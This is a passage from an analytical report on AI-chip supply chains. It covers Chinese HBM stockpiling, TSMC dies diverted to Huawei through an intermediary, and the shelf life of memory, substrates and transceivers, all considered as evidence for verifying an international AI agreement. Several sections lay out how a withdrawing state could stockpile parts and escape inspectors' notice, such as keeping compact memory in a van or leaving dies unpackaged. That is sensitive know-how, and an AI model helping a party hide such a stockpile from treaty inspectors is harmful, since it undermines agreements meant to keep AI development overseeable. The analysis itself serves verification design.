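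Samsung then expected to sell less HBM in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Korea Times (2025). This is consistent with Chinese customers having bought early. But the memory executive Kim Jae-june also blamed a temporary gap in demand as major customers waited for an improved product, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025). Samsung did not say how much of the expected fall each cause explained.

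Annual trade figures don't settle whether Chinese buyers stockpiled memory either. Samsung's exports to China rose by 53.9 per cent in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025), but that total includes phones, televisions, displays and every kind of chip. Samsung's *2024 Interim Business Report* (2024) also puts the rise in its average memory price at about 55 per cent, which could account for most of the increase in exports without any extra volume.

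The same report shows that HBM is a small part of Samsung's total output. In the first nine months of 2024, Samsung made memory equivalent to about 1.7 trillion one-gigabit chips. Seven million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each would be 0.5 per cent of an average month's production, so an inspector who saw only a company's total memory output would miss a stockpile big enough for hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

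Monthly South Korean export data should give a better test, since Bernstein estimated HBM revenue from export statistics in 2026. An analyst would need to include January 2025 as well as December 2024 because of the transitional clause, and would also need to count shipments that went through Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The accounts of Samsung's distributor are another possible check on the reported purchase. In their April article, Patel and colleagues describe the Taiwanese company CoAsia Electronics as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China. If CoAsia handled the stacks, a huge sale in December should have raised its revenue then, but the article dates the jump in revenue to 2025, after the controls began. Samsung may have sold the earlier stacks directly.

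The evidence for a large stockpile is good. The total of 13 million stacks is plausible but unconfirmed, and the claim of 7 million in one month is doubtful. Even a much smaller purchase would matter for an AI agreement, because a tenth of the 7 million stacks is enough for about 61,000 working accelerators at a packaging yield of 70 per cent.

### Which purchases were legal

The United States did not enforce a countrywide control on HBM exports to China until 31 December 2024. Before then, Samsung could sell HBM to most Chinese companies without a licence, even though the rule had taken effect four weeks earlier.

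Huawei, by contrast, had been on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, since 2019. In 2020 the US government extended the restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign companies make with American equipment, which cut it off from TSMC. The extension also covered memory, so a seller who knew that HBM was going to Huawei would normally have needed a licence.

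| Transaction | Before 31 December 2024 | From 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung sells HBM to a Chinese company under no special restrictions | No licence needed | Licence needed, with refusal the normal policy |
| A seller knowingly supplies HBM to Huawei | Licence normally needed | Licence needed, with refusal the normal policy |
| One unrestricted Chinese company sells stored HBM to another | No licence needed | Licence needed |
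| A company uses HBM from its own warehouse as originally planned | No licence needed | No licence needed |

CSIS writes that the leak gave Huawei ample time to acquire HBM legally, but also that Huawei may have bought it through shell companies. Patel and colleagues describe Samsung's Chinese customers as passing the memory on to Huawei. If so, Samsung's sales to those customers may have been legal even though the resale to Huawei was not. Whether Samsung broke any rule would depend on what it knew about its customers' plans, and none of these accounts shows that it knew they would supply Huawei.

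American law also has limited force inside China. The new licence requirement covers transfers between Chinese companies, but CSIS thinks the United States does not expect Chinese firms in China to comply with its export rules. The controls work mainly by deterring foreign sellers, so once a memory stack had reached China, little stopped companies there from transferring it to one another.

### How far a control date resembles a withdrawal notice

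A control date and a withdrawal notice both give buyers a deadline. The August leaks came four months before the December rule, and Finke recommends a withdrawal notice of the same length. But the two situations differ in important ways, so the reported Chinese purchase does not by itself show that a state could buy millions of stacks during such a notice period.

A state leaving an agreement chooses the date itself, whereas Chinese companies had to guess when the controls would come and what they would cover. Even so, the companies started buying in earnest about seven months before the leaks. A state planning to withdraw could place its orders years ahead and give notice only when its warehouses were full. If the other members start watching for large orders only after the notice, they will probably be too late.

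Sellers would also be in a different position during a withdrawal. In 2024 Samsung had memory to sell, few other customers for it, and legal permission to sell it to Chinese buyers until the last day of the year. In a withdrawal, the main supplier countries would probably be members of the agreement and would want to stop deliveries at once, though whether they could would depend on their own laws. The US government could have stopped sales immediately in 2024, since the same December rule applied some of its other provisions at once and staggered the rest to give companies time to adjust. An agreement could avoid a similar rush by requiring members to suspend HBM sales on the day a state gives notice of withdrawal.

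Without such a suspension, a long notice period could make the problem worse. In four months, a buyer can get only the stacks that already exist or are in production. The twelve-month notice period in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave enough time to order and receive new stacks before the limits lapse. With a suspension in place, the departing state gets no extra supply from abroad during a longer notice period, and everyone else has more time to respond.

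Sellers might strongly oppose a suspension, because an agreement that reduced demand for AI chips could leave all three big manufacturers with more HBM than they could sell, as Samsung had in 2024.

The case is much less informative about detection, because no inspectors were counting the memory. A treaty with declarations and inspections might have exposed the buildup early, or it might have led the buyers to hide it better. Journalists learned of the stockpiling within months from people in the industry, but the amount was still in dispute more than a year later.

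The stockpiling was hard to track partly because so many companies were buying. Tencent, a satellite maker and a chip startup could each have a plausible reason for a modest order, and only the national total would look alarming. Counting sales is easier than counting purchases, because each of the three big memory manufacturers knows what it has shipped. If an agreement required them to report every sale by destination, its members would have a far better count than anyone outside Samsung has of the 2024 purchases.

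## Chip dies obtained through intermediaries

Counting sales by destination works only if the seller knows where the goods will end up. Huawei paired much of its stockpiled memory with logic dies made by TSMC. TSMC knew exactly how many dies it had shipped, but it had sent them to another customer.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator until US restrictions stopped it in 2020, and says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September of that year. Under US law, TSMC needs a licence to make chips for Huawei, or to make certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer.

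In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a later Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC die inside. The analysts matched it to a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process designed for high clock speeds, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The packaging looked like TSMC's CoWoS, but they suspected it was a Chinese copy. If they were right, Huawei had obtained bare dies, and a Chinese company had added the memory.

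Reuters and The Information reported that the dies had come through Sophgo, a Chinese company that designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. Sophgo had allegedly ordered them from TSMC and passed them on. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Heise found the allegation surprising because Sophgo has links to Bitmain, a cryptocurrency hardware maker that depends on TSMC and so had a lot to lose.

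The case against Sophgo is still fairly strong. The chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Reuters sources quoted in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The US government added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. CSIS also cites an unnamed Taiwanese official who told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. None of this shows who delivered the dies to Huawei or how many other companies handled them first.

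Sophgo has its own products, so Epoch AI's description of it as a shell company is misleading. A real chip designer is also harder to identify as an intermediary than a shell company is, because it has an obvious reason to order chips.

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the teardown. In October 2024 it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained one type of chip it had made for a customer, according to its annual report for 2024. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or better to China.

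In its annual report for 2025, TSMC argues that a foundry has limited knowledge of who uses its customers' products and may be unable to check a chip's performance independently. But Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company based in China, because the design was for AI and the risk of diversion was high.

Heim has the better argument. A foundry knows how big a die is, even if it may not know exactly how fast the chip will run. This die measured 666 square millimetres, almost five times the size of a recent Huawei phone processor. Its size is a good reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove that the chip exceeds a performance limit.

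The order's value would have attracted less attention. In their April 2025 article, Patel and colleagues estimated that the purchases through Sophgo were worth about $500 million, roughly 0.6 per cent of TSMC's 2024 revenue. If the orders were spread over several years, the share in any one year was smaller.

American rules have since given foundries and chip designers more responsibility. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Foundry Rule, which allows foundries to make advanced chips freely only for approved companies. CSIS hoped this would close the route, but warned that an approved company might be tempted to act as the next intermediary.

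*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that a further rule in November 2026 stopped foundries from relying on customers' specifications. Designers must now prove that their chips comply. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in response, and the rule threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. An AI agreement that relied on checks at the foundry could cause similar disruption unless it gave designers time to get their chips approved.

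### What the teardowns prove

In the Ascend 910C teardowns reported in October 2025, TechInsights found both older foreign memory and logic dies that it again traced to TSMC, according to Bloomberg.

A teardown is good evidence of origin because each manufacturer's process leaves physical features in the silicon. It can also identify the generation of the process or the memory. Its findings are harder for a buyer to deny than claims from anonymous sources. Huawei, for example, could hardly have dismissed the TSMC die as a rumour.

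Finding a TSMC die in one Huawei accelerator proves only that Huawei had at least one such die. Examining more accelerators helps to estimate what share of them contain TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues write that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They do not give the number of samples. If there were ten, chosen at random, one could be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of all the accelerators had TSMC dies.

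But the samples were probably not random, because investigators examine whatever chips they can get, and several may come from the same batch. Even a reliable percentage would apply only to finished accelerators, not to dies in storage. To convert it into a number of dies, an analyst would also need to know how many accelerators Huawei had made.

A teardown also cannot show when the dies changed hands or what route they took. If an analyst can date the packaging, the die must have arrived by then, but it could have sat in a warehouse for a week or two years first. Investigators linked the die to Sophgo by comparing it with TSMC's orders, which an inspector without access to the foundry's records could not have done.

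### How many dies Huawei received

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so CSIS calculated that they were enough for 1 million 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 75 per cent, about 750,000 of those would work. Each has roughly 60 per cent of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running AI models.

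Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. They had earlier divided the dies into enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which uses all 2.9 million and leaves no allowance for packaging losses. Heim gave a similar estimate of nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. He and SemiAnalysis may have used some of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

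The estimates do not strictly contradict each other, since 2.9 million is "more than 2 million". The officials may have given a number they were sure of, while the other two gave their best estimates. Later deliveries can't explain the gap, because CSIS published its figure in March 2025, months after TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Other intermediaries probably don't explain it either, since Heim got close to 3 million by counting only the chips that matched Sophgo's design.

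Different assumptions about yield could also explain the difference. If a 7-nanometre wafer costs $10,000, a round number used for illustration, the reported $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. CSIS estimates that about 80 Ascend dies fit on each, making 4 million in total, but some would be defective. Huawei would get 2.9 million good dies if 72 per cent worked, and 2 million if half did. Neither organisation has published a calculation like this, so it shows only that both figures are plausible.

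TSMC could largely settle the question, because it knows how many wafers it shipped and probably has a good idea of the yield, but it has not published either number.

### Whether TSMC paid a $1 billion penalty

There is no evidence that, by March 2026, the US government had imposed the $1 billion fine that many accounts of the case mention. The figure comes from the Reuters report of April 2025, in which two unnamed people said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. At that point the government had taken no public action. Bloomberg's summary of the story, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025), also describes the fine only as a possibility and adds that it was unclear how or when the matter would be resolved.

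About a week later, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". They may have mistaken the possible penalty for an actual one. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion based on their own figure of $500 million.

In its March 2026 annual report, TSMC discloses no penalty and says it is still cooperating with the authorities. The only material legal proceeding it lists is a patent dispute. There is also some indirect evidence that no $1 billion fine had been imposed. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252.5 million penalty against the equipment maker Applied Materials. Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* describes that penalty as one of the bureau's largest to date, and a $1 billion fine would have been about four times as big.

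The case shows that an intermediary can get millions of dies past a foundry, but it doesn't yet show what a foundry pays for letting that happen. The $1 billion is therefore not a precedent for setting penalties in an AI agreement.

### How long discovery took

No one has published the dates when TSMC made or shipped the dies, so the delay before discovery can only be estimated. The estimate also depends on the starting point chosen.

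| Starting point | Teardown | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC starts processing the wafer for the 910B die, at the latest around May 2024 | October 2024 | At least 5 months |
| Chinese customers reportedly receive their first 910Bs, 2022 | October 2024 | About 2 to 3 years, if those chips had TSMC dies |
| TSMC makes its last shipments to Sophgo, around October 2024 | October 2025 (910C) | At least 11 months, if the dies came through Sophgo |

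The five months in the first row are the production time estimated earlier. They exclude any time in storage and the time TechInsights needed to find and examine a chip, so the real delay was almost certainly longer.

The second row is less certain. heise reports that large Chinese internet companies such as Baidu had unofficially been receiving the 910B since 2022, but does not identify who made the dies in those early chips. Epoch AI dates the Sophgo purchase to 2024. If that is right and complete, the first dies went undetected for less than ten months, and the earliest 910Bs must have used dies from somewhere else. Heim described the production as taking place over "recent years", which suggests a longer delay before detection. A range of six months to two years seems reasonable.

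By the time of the first teardown, Huawei had probably used only a minority of the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each. Even if almost half had been 910Cs, and a quarter of all packages had failed, the year's production would have used only about 1 million dies. Out of 2.9 million, that would leave at least 1.9 million unpackaged at the end of 2024. With the lower estimate of 2 million, half would be left. (Any TSMC dies that Huawei used before 2024 would reduce the remainder.)

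The discovery stopped new deliveries but left Huawei with a large stock that no one could take back. An inspector who counted only finished accelerators at the end of 2024 would have missed most of the computing capacity that Huawei could build from its dies.

A state preparing to leave an agreement would be harder to catch than Huawei was. TechInsights found the TSMC die because Huawei had packaged it in an accelerator that an outsider could obtain. A state that stored its dies until the day it withdrew would leave no finished products to examine. Teardowns would reveal the stockpile only after the withdrawal, and perhaps not even then if the state kept all its accelerators in its own data centres. To find the dies earlier, the other members would have to inspect foundry records, warehouses or packaging plants.

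### A bridge to domestic production

Patel and colleagues call the TSMC dies a "die bank" and credit them with getting Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased production. Their output figures support this. They estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 75 per cent, the two years' production would have needed between 2.6 and 3 million dies. A bank of 2.9 million could have supplied nearly all of these, and a bank of 2 million at least two-thirds.

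Their forecast that SMIC would produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025 is harder to reconcile with this account. Those chips would take about 2.5 million dies, and if SMIC had made that many, Huawei would hardly have needed TSMC's dies that year. The figure may include dies from both companies.

SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, but not very many. In early 2025 it could process about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, and only about 20 per cent of the Ascend dies on them were fully functional, according to CSIS. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 per cent, which CSIS's industry sources disputed. At a 20 per cent yield, SMIC would need all of its 7-nanometre capacity for nine months to make 2.9 million good dies, or for just over six months to make 2 million.

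SMIC could not have used all of that capacity for Huawei's accelerators, since Huawei also needed 7-nanometre chips for its phones, laptops and telecoms equipment. With a tenth of the capacity, SMIC would have needed more than five years to make 2 million dies. The stockpile saved less time than that, because SMIC was expanding and Huawei could have made fewer phones. Still, the estimate shows how much work the stored dies spared SMIC while it was learning to make large chips.

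Stockpiled machines helped SMIC expand. Its main shortage was in American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection, rather than in lithography, the printing of circuits onto wafers. Other Chinese fabs had bought such equipment by telling suppliers they would use it only for older types of chip, and some of it was never used. CSIS's sources say SMIC obtained machines from three of these fabs in a deal completed in early 2025, and one source described the original purchases as a "buy everything you can, while you can" strategy. SMIC was then aiming for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of the year.

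By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC had enough capacity to make meaningful numbers of Ascend dies, and expected the supply of dies to stop limiting production by the end of the year. They predicted that the bank of TSMC dies would run out within nine months, or around June 2026, about 20 months after TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. The bank thus lasted long enough for SMIC to take over, although by then memory was becoming the main limit on production.

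A state that repurposes a fab might rely on stored dies for less time. In the worked example above, the state needs only 200,000 of them to keep its packaging lines running until its own fab delivers, a tenth of the lower estimate for Huawei. However, the example assumes that the fab's staff already know its process and that it produces good dies at full speed from month 4. If the fab had SMIC's difficulties with large dies, the state would want to store many more.

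Huawei also changed its design as it came to depend on SMIC. Its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of 666. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered evenly across the wafer, a process in which 20 per cent of the larger dies work would produce about 38 per cent working dies at the smaller size. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 54 working dies per wafer instead of 16, with roughly twice the total area. A state that plans to switch from foreign dies to its own may therefore need a second chip design, with different substrates and perhaps different memory.

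## How well substrates, networking parts and memory can be stored

After Huawei switched to smaller dies, some parts stored for its earlier chips would not have fit the new ones, whatever their condition. Parts can also deteriorate in storage, some much faster than others. A state deciding what to store would have to consider both risks, as well as how many of each part its cluster needs.

### Parts in a 100,000-accelerator cluster

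Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a good system to count because a technical paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), describes its hardware in detail. The system connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. It has 48 servers, each with eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Another 112 switch chips in four separate racks link the servers, for a total of 448 switch chips. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, each carrying 400 gigabits per second.

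| Part | One CloudMatrix 384 | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 100,000 |
| Logic dies in the accelerators | 768 | 200,000 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 800,000 |
| Ordinary processors | 192 | 50,000 |
| Switch chips | 448 | 117,000 |
| Optical transceivers | 6,912 | 1.8 million |
| Racks | 16 | 4,200 |

The right-hand column scales the system up in proportion, without spares or packaging losses. It probably understates the networking parts needed. Of the 18 transceivers per accelerator, 14 belong to the fast network inside each system and four to a second network that links systems, according to a summary on the technology site BestHub. Connecting about 260 systems would probably take an extra layer of switches in the second network, which would add roughly two transceivers per accelerator, so a real cluster might need 2 million transceivers. The second network would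 also need Ethernet switches, which are not included in the 448 switch chips.

Other designs need far fewer transceivers. Huawei's system uses optical links even over short distances, where Nvidia's closest equivalent uses copper cable. Nvidia announced a similar optical system in 2022 but never put it into production, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the cost, power use and unreliability of so many transceivers.

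A state that ran short of transceivers could also give up the fast network between servers. Many clusters already keep the most communication-heavy work within a single server and use a slower network for the rest. In the CloudMatrix design, this would cut the number of transceivers needed from 1.8 million to about 400,000, but training would be slower. A state could therefore work around a shortage of transceivers more easily than a shortage of memory, since an accelerator designed for HBM does not work without it.

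The switch chips may be harder to get than the transceivers. A CloudMatrix system needs more switch chips than accelerators, and Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes them for Huawei through shell companies and that Huawei is storing them. They give unit counts for memory but not for switch chips, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If they are right, the stock leaves more of SMIC's capacity for accelerators, because SMIC does not have to make those switch chips.

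The fab in the worked example makes 50,000 accelerator dies a month. If it also had to make 117,000 switch chips, and each took as much capacity as one accelerator die, it would need another 2.3 months. A stock of switch chips would save this time, unless memory or packaging was what limited production.

### Which parts fit only one design

Substrates are the most specialised of the parts a state might buy. The contacts on the underside of a chip are too small and too close together for a circuit board, so the layers of the substrate spread the connections out to a coarser grid, according to the Polymer Innovation Blog, a site about electronic materials. The pads on top of the substrate must fit a particular chip assembly, the pads underneath must fit a particular board, and the wiring between them must deliver power where that chip draws it.

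Moving a memory stack or changing the die size normally means designing a new substrate. For example, Huawei's smaller dies made any substrates left over from the old accelerator useless for the new one.

A state that wants to store substrates therefore has good reason to stick with an accelerator that it made before the agreement. Ordering substrates for an untested chip is risky because the first samples may have a fault that requires a new layout, and the agreement would presumably forbid making samples.

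An existing design avoids that risk, but inspectors would probably recognize it. The worked example needs 143,000 substrates. Substrates in general have many civilian uses, but a state would struggle to explain having that many laid out for a known AI accelerator, because a finished accelerator substrate has only one use.

Transceivers are much more flexible. They plug into standard sockets, so a module can work in most switches and servers with the right socket and speed. The second network in CloudMatrix uses a common form of Ethernet. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), this network can extend across several systems and to servers with the older Ascend 910B. A state could store transceivers before choosing an accelerator, or install them in ordinary data centres and move them later.

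The transceivers in CloudMatrix are somewhat less interchangeable than most because they are linear pluggable optics, which leave out the usual signal-processing chip to save power and money. The equipment at each end has to clean up the signal instead, so a module that works with one switch may perform badly with another.

Switch chips vary more in how widely they can be used. An Ethernet switch chip is useful in almost any data centre, but the 448 switch chips in a CloudMatrix system use Huawei's Unified Bus protocol and are of little use without Huawei's processors.

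### Moisture and solder

Chips in plastic packages absorb moisture from the air. This usually does no harm until a factory solders the chip in place at more than 200°C. The water then expands rapidly and can crack the package or peel its layers apart.

The main industry standard for preventing this damage is IPC/JEDEC's *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture, Reflow, and Process Sensitive Devices* (2018). IPC is an electronics trade association, and JEDEC sets standards for the chip industry. The standard sets a minimum shelf life of 12 months for parts in a sealed moisture-barrier bag. The more detailed limits below come from an older edition, IPC/JEDEC's *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture/Reflow Sensitive Surface Mount Devices* (2005).

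| Storage conditions | Time limit before soldering |
|---|---|
| Sealed bag with a drying agent, below 40°C and 90% humidity | At least 12 months |
| Dry cabinet at 5% humidity or less | None |
| Dry cabinet at 10% humidity or less | Depends on the part |
| Open factory air, up to 30°C and 60% humidity | 24 hours to a year for most moisture-sensitive parts |

The 12 months are a minimum, and parts do not expire when that period ends. Each bag contains a card with spots that change colour in humid air. If the card still indicates dry air after 12 months, a factory can solder the parts as usual. The card typically stays accurate for up to five years. Paul Austen, a project engineer at Electronic Controls Design, says the options are to check and reseal the bags every 12 months or to use a cabinet at 5 per cent humidity or less.

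Even a large stock of memory would need few cabinets. An HBM stack covers about a square centimetre and is less than a millimetre thick. By a rough estimate, 1.14 million of them in trays would take up a few cubic metres, so they would fit in a van. Inspectors would be unlikely to find them by looking for a large warehouse.

If parts have absorbed too much moisture, a factory can usually bake them dry. According to the 2005 edition, most packages need between 3 and 48 hours at 125°C, depending on their thickness, their sensitivity and how long they were exposed. Packages with stacked dies need up to 96 hours after a long exposure. Baking restores the full time allowed in open air, and sealing the parts in a fresh bag restarts the 12 months.

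However, the standard also limits a part's total baking time above 90°C to 96 hours over its life, unless the supplier says otherwise. Heat oxidises the solder surfaces and thickens the brittle compounds that form where solder meets other metals. A stacked-die package could therefore go through the full 96-hour bake only once. The bake would add little delay to a breakout, though, since assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

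The standard applies to loose HBM stacks only by analogy, because it covers parts that a factory solders to circuit boards, and a packaging plant attaches HBM stacks to an interposer instead. Moisture is probably a similar problem for them, but their contacts are much smaller.

Dry air also does not stop all ageing. SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices*, another engineering standard, lists three processes that continue whatever the storage conditions. Tin can grow fine metal whiskers that cause short circuits, metal plating can diffuse into the layer beneath it, and brittle compounds can form at solder joints. *Solderability after Long Term Storage*, by the consultancy DfR Solutions, describes the loss of solderability as the biggest challenge in long-term storage.

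Tests on old parts suggest that they store well. The American chipmaker Texas Instruments once chose to limit storage to two years. It then examined 11 types of device with solder-ball contacts that had been stored in a warehouse for two to ten years. It concluded that such parts can last more than ten years, and that some chips with metal leads can last more than 15. AERI's *Texas Instruments White Paper* describes a later study of 56 lots, some of them 21 years old.

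Texas Instruments has an interest in selling old stock, and its parts are much simpler than HBM. An HBM stack connects to the interposer through thousands of solder bumps, each a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. A thin layer of oxide matters more on a contact that small than on an ordinary solder ball.

Long storage of unpackaged chips is common enough to have its own standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Electronic components* (2017) sets conditions for storing bare dies and wafers, including those with solder bumps, for more than 12 months. Another part of the series emphasizes memories and partly assembled products. HBM and logic dies would probably last several years in good storage, though tests of HBM itself would be better evidence.

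A small share of bad stacks could spoil a much larger share of accelerators, because each accelerator needs eight good stacks. If 2 per cent of the stored stacks have failed and the packaging plant does not notice, about 15 per cent of the accelerators will contain at least one bad stack, and a packaging yield of 70 per cent will fall to 60 per cent. If 10 per cent of the stacks have failed, 57 per cent of the accelerators will contain a bad one.

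A state could avoid most of these losses by testing every stack just before packaging. It would then lose only the bad stacks, and could store extra to replace them. If 2 per cent of stacks failed each year (an invented rate), a state that wanted 1.14 million good stacks after five years would have to store about 1.26 million. It would also need enough memory testers to keep up with its packaging lines.

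### Substrates and uncured film

Package substrates resemble small, very fine circuit boards, so the rules for boards are a rough guide to how well substrates keep. IPC's *Standard for Printed Board Handling and Storage* (2020, revised 2024) explains that absorbed water can force a board's layers apart during soldering, as it does in a chip. The water can also strain the metal linings of the holes that connect the layers.

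Heimsch (2018), in *PCBs Are Moisture-Sensitive Devices*, quotes an earlier IPC guideline that typically limits a board's moisture to 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of its resin's weight. Baking can dry a board that exceeds the limit, but the guideline advises manufacturers to avoid baking if they can. As little as four to six hours at 125°C can make boards with one common solder coating impossible to solder. The guideline also recommends against baking boards that have only a thin organic coating over the copper.

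Heimsch, who works for Super Dry, a company that sells drying equipment, favours a gentler method of drying boards at 40 to 60°C in air with less than 1 per cent humidity. A state with time to prepare could use this method or, better, keep the substrates dry from the start.

Circuit boards have short commercial shelf lives. The circuit-board site PCBSync gives sealed boards 6 to 12 months, depending on the surface finish, and roughly half that in ordinary air. An adviser on the industry site CircuitNet says most suppliers guarantee six months in an unopened package. Suppliers have reason to be cautious with guarantees, so well-kept boards probably last longer. But a state would take a bigger risk relying on five-year-old substrates than on five-year-old memory.

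Substrates can also warp in storage. A substrate consists of copper, resin and glass cloth, which expand by different amounts when heated, and only its core contains the glass cloth that stiffens it. If the resin absorbs moisture unevenly or its internal stresses relax, the substrate can bend, and some of the chip's contacts may then miss their pads. This matters most for large packages such as AI accelerators. Baking removes the moisture but may not flatten the substrate, so a state would have to measure how flat its stored substrates are and discard the bent ones.

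A state could store the materials instead, since they do not tie it to one chip. But the ABF film between a substrate's layers is a poor choice because its resin and hardener are already mixed. Gotro (2018), in *Polymers in Electronic Packaging*, explains that the mixture needs high heat to start curing, typically 90 minutes at 180 to 190°C, so that the film can keep for a time at room temperature.

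Uncured resin can harden slowly in storage. Partly hardened film flows less easily into the gaps between the copper wires. Drying cannot reverse the hardening, and baking speeds it up.

The Taiwanese manufacturer Nanya limits storage of prepreg, a material similar to ABF but reinforced with glass cloth, to three months below 23°C and six months below 5°C, according to PCBSync. ABF has a different recipe and may keep for longer, but a state should not count on storing it for years.

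A state with a working substrate industry could rotate its stock of film, using the oldest for permitted products, such as server processors, and putting new film in cold storage. This would give it a constant reserve with an ordinary commercial explanation. Once imports stopped, however, the state would have to turn the film into substrates before it expired. Film no longer expires in this way once it has been cured in a finished substrate.

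Networking parts are easier to store. The IPC/JEDEC limits apply directly to loose switch chips, but a state could store finished switches, whose chips are already soldered. The 2005 edition of the standard exempts chips that go into sockets because they never pass through a soldering oven. The same reasoning applies to finished transceivers, which are installed without soldering.

Dirt on the optical connectors and slow corrosion are more likely problems for transceivers. A technician can replace a faulty module in minutes, so a state could buy some spares to cover those that fail in storage. A failed HBM stack, by contrast, usually ruins the whole accelerator.

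### How quickly stored parts become obsolete

An HBM stack has to match the processor's memory interface, which is part of the logic die and determines how many connections the memory has, where they are and how fast they run. HBM4, for example, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as earlier generations. A state that has stored second-generation HBM must keep making processors with a second-generation interface until the memory runs out. Capacity can matter too, as with the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies bought in 2024.

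A memory stock therefore determines much of the accelerator's design. The state can still improve the processor's arithmetic units, but a faster processor gains little if the old memory cannot supply data quickly enough, and more of its performance goes unused as it improves.

The need to match memory to the processor also affects how a stock combines with new supply. The worked example adds stored stacks to the output of the state's own memory line, which assumes that both are the same type. If the line makes a newer generation, the state must either use two processor designs, each with its own masks, interposer and substrate, or leave one supply of memory unused.

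Parts that fit can still become outdated. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within months or years. He proposes an agreement that would let states import large numbers of such chips only if they followed international safeguards. A state outside the agreement could not rely on a stockpile, since its companies would need a steady supply of new chips to compete at the frontier. The argument should apply equally to stored HBM.

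But it depends on the frontier continuing to move. Suppose the performance of the best accelerators doubles every D years. An accelerator built from parts that are t years out of date then has a relative performance of

2^(−t/D)

An agreement that slowed progress could make a stockpile keep its value for much longer. If performance doubles every two years, an accelerator that was the best available three years ago has 35 per cent of the performance of the best new one. If an agreement lengthened the doubling time to eight years, it would have 77 per cent, and under a complete freeze it would have 100 per cent. These doubling times are only illustrations.

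An agreement that banned the production of AI chips would remove most of the commercial reason to develop better ones. Some progress might continue, because manufacturers would go on improving phone and server processors. A repurposed fab could use some of those improvements in an AI chip, and the stored memory might then limit the chip's performance.

Relative performance also matters less to a state planning a breakout than to a company selling AI services. An old accelerator provides as much computing capacity as it did when new. If training methods improved while the stock sat in storage, the same capacity would be enough to train a more capable model.

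The age of the parts would matter more if the other members responded by making newer chips. But they would need working factories and time, and a state that wanted only one large training run might finish it before those chips were ready. Belfield's argument is convincing for export controls in a fast-moving industry, but it is little reassurance to members of an agreement that freezes the frontier.

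### Which parts are worth storing

In the worked example, the fab delivers its first dies in month 4, so substrates that arrive by then cause no delay. A state with its own substrate plants and film has four months to make the first batch, so it would gain little by storing finished substrates.

A state that imports its film, as China mostly does, could gain much more, because developing a substitute could take far longer than four months. Substrate plants could also be a problem, since Ajinomoto thinks their production capacity may become the real bottleneck, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*.

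The state needs transceivers only when its first accelerators are ready, about two months after the first dies. In a CloudMatrix design, producing 17,500 accelerators a month would require 315,000 transceivers a month. China's large transceiver industry could probably divert that many from other customers, provided it still had enough lasers. A state without such an industry would benefit more from stockpiling transceivers.

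HBM is the most attractive part to store for a state with no memory plant, because it probably keeps for years, takes up little space and is slow to replace. Uncured film is the least attractive, because it expires soonest and leaves the most work to do. The savings below are rough estimates, mostly from the worked example, and assume the state has enough of everything else.

| Part | Storage life | Design dependence | Civilian use | Likely time saved |
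|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Probably several years if dry | Must match the processor's memory interface | Very little outside AI | From nothing to 14 months; 21 to 28 months if the state must build a memory plant |
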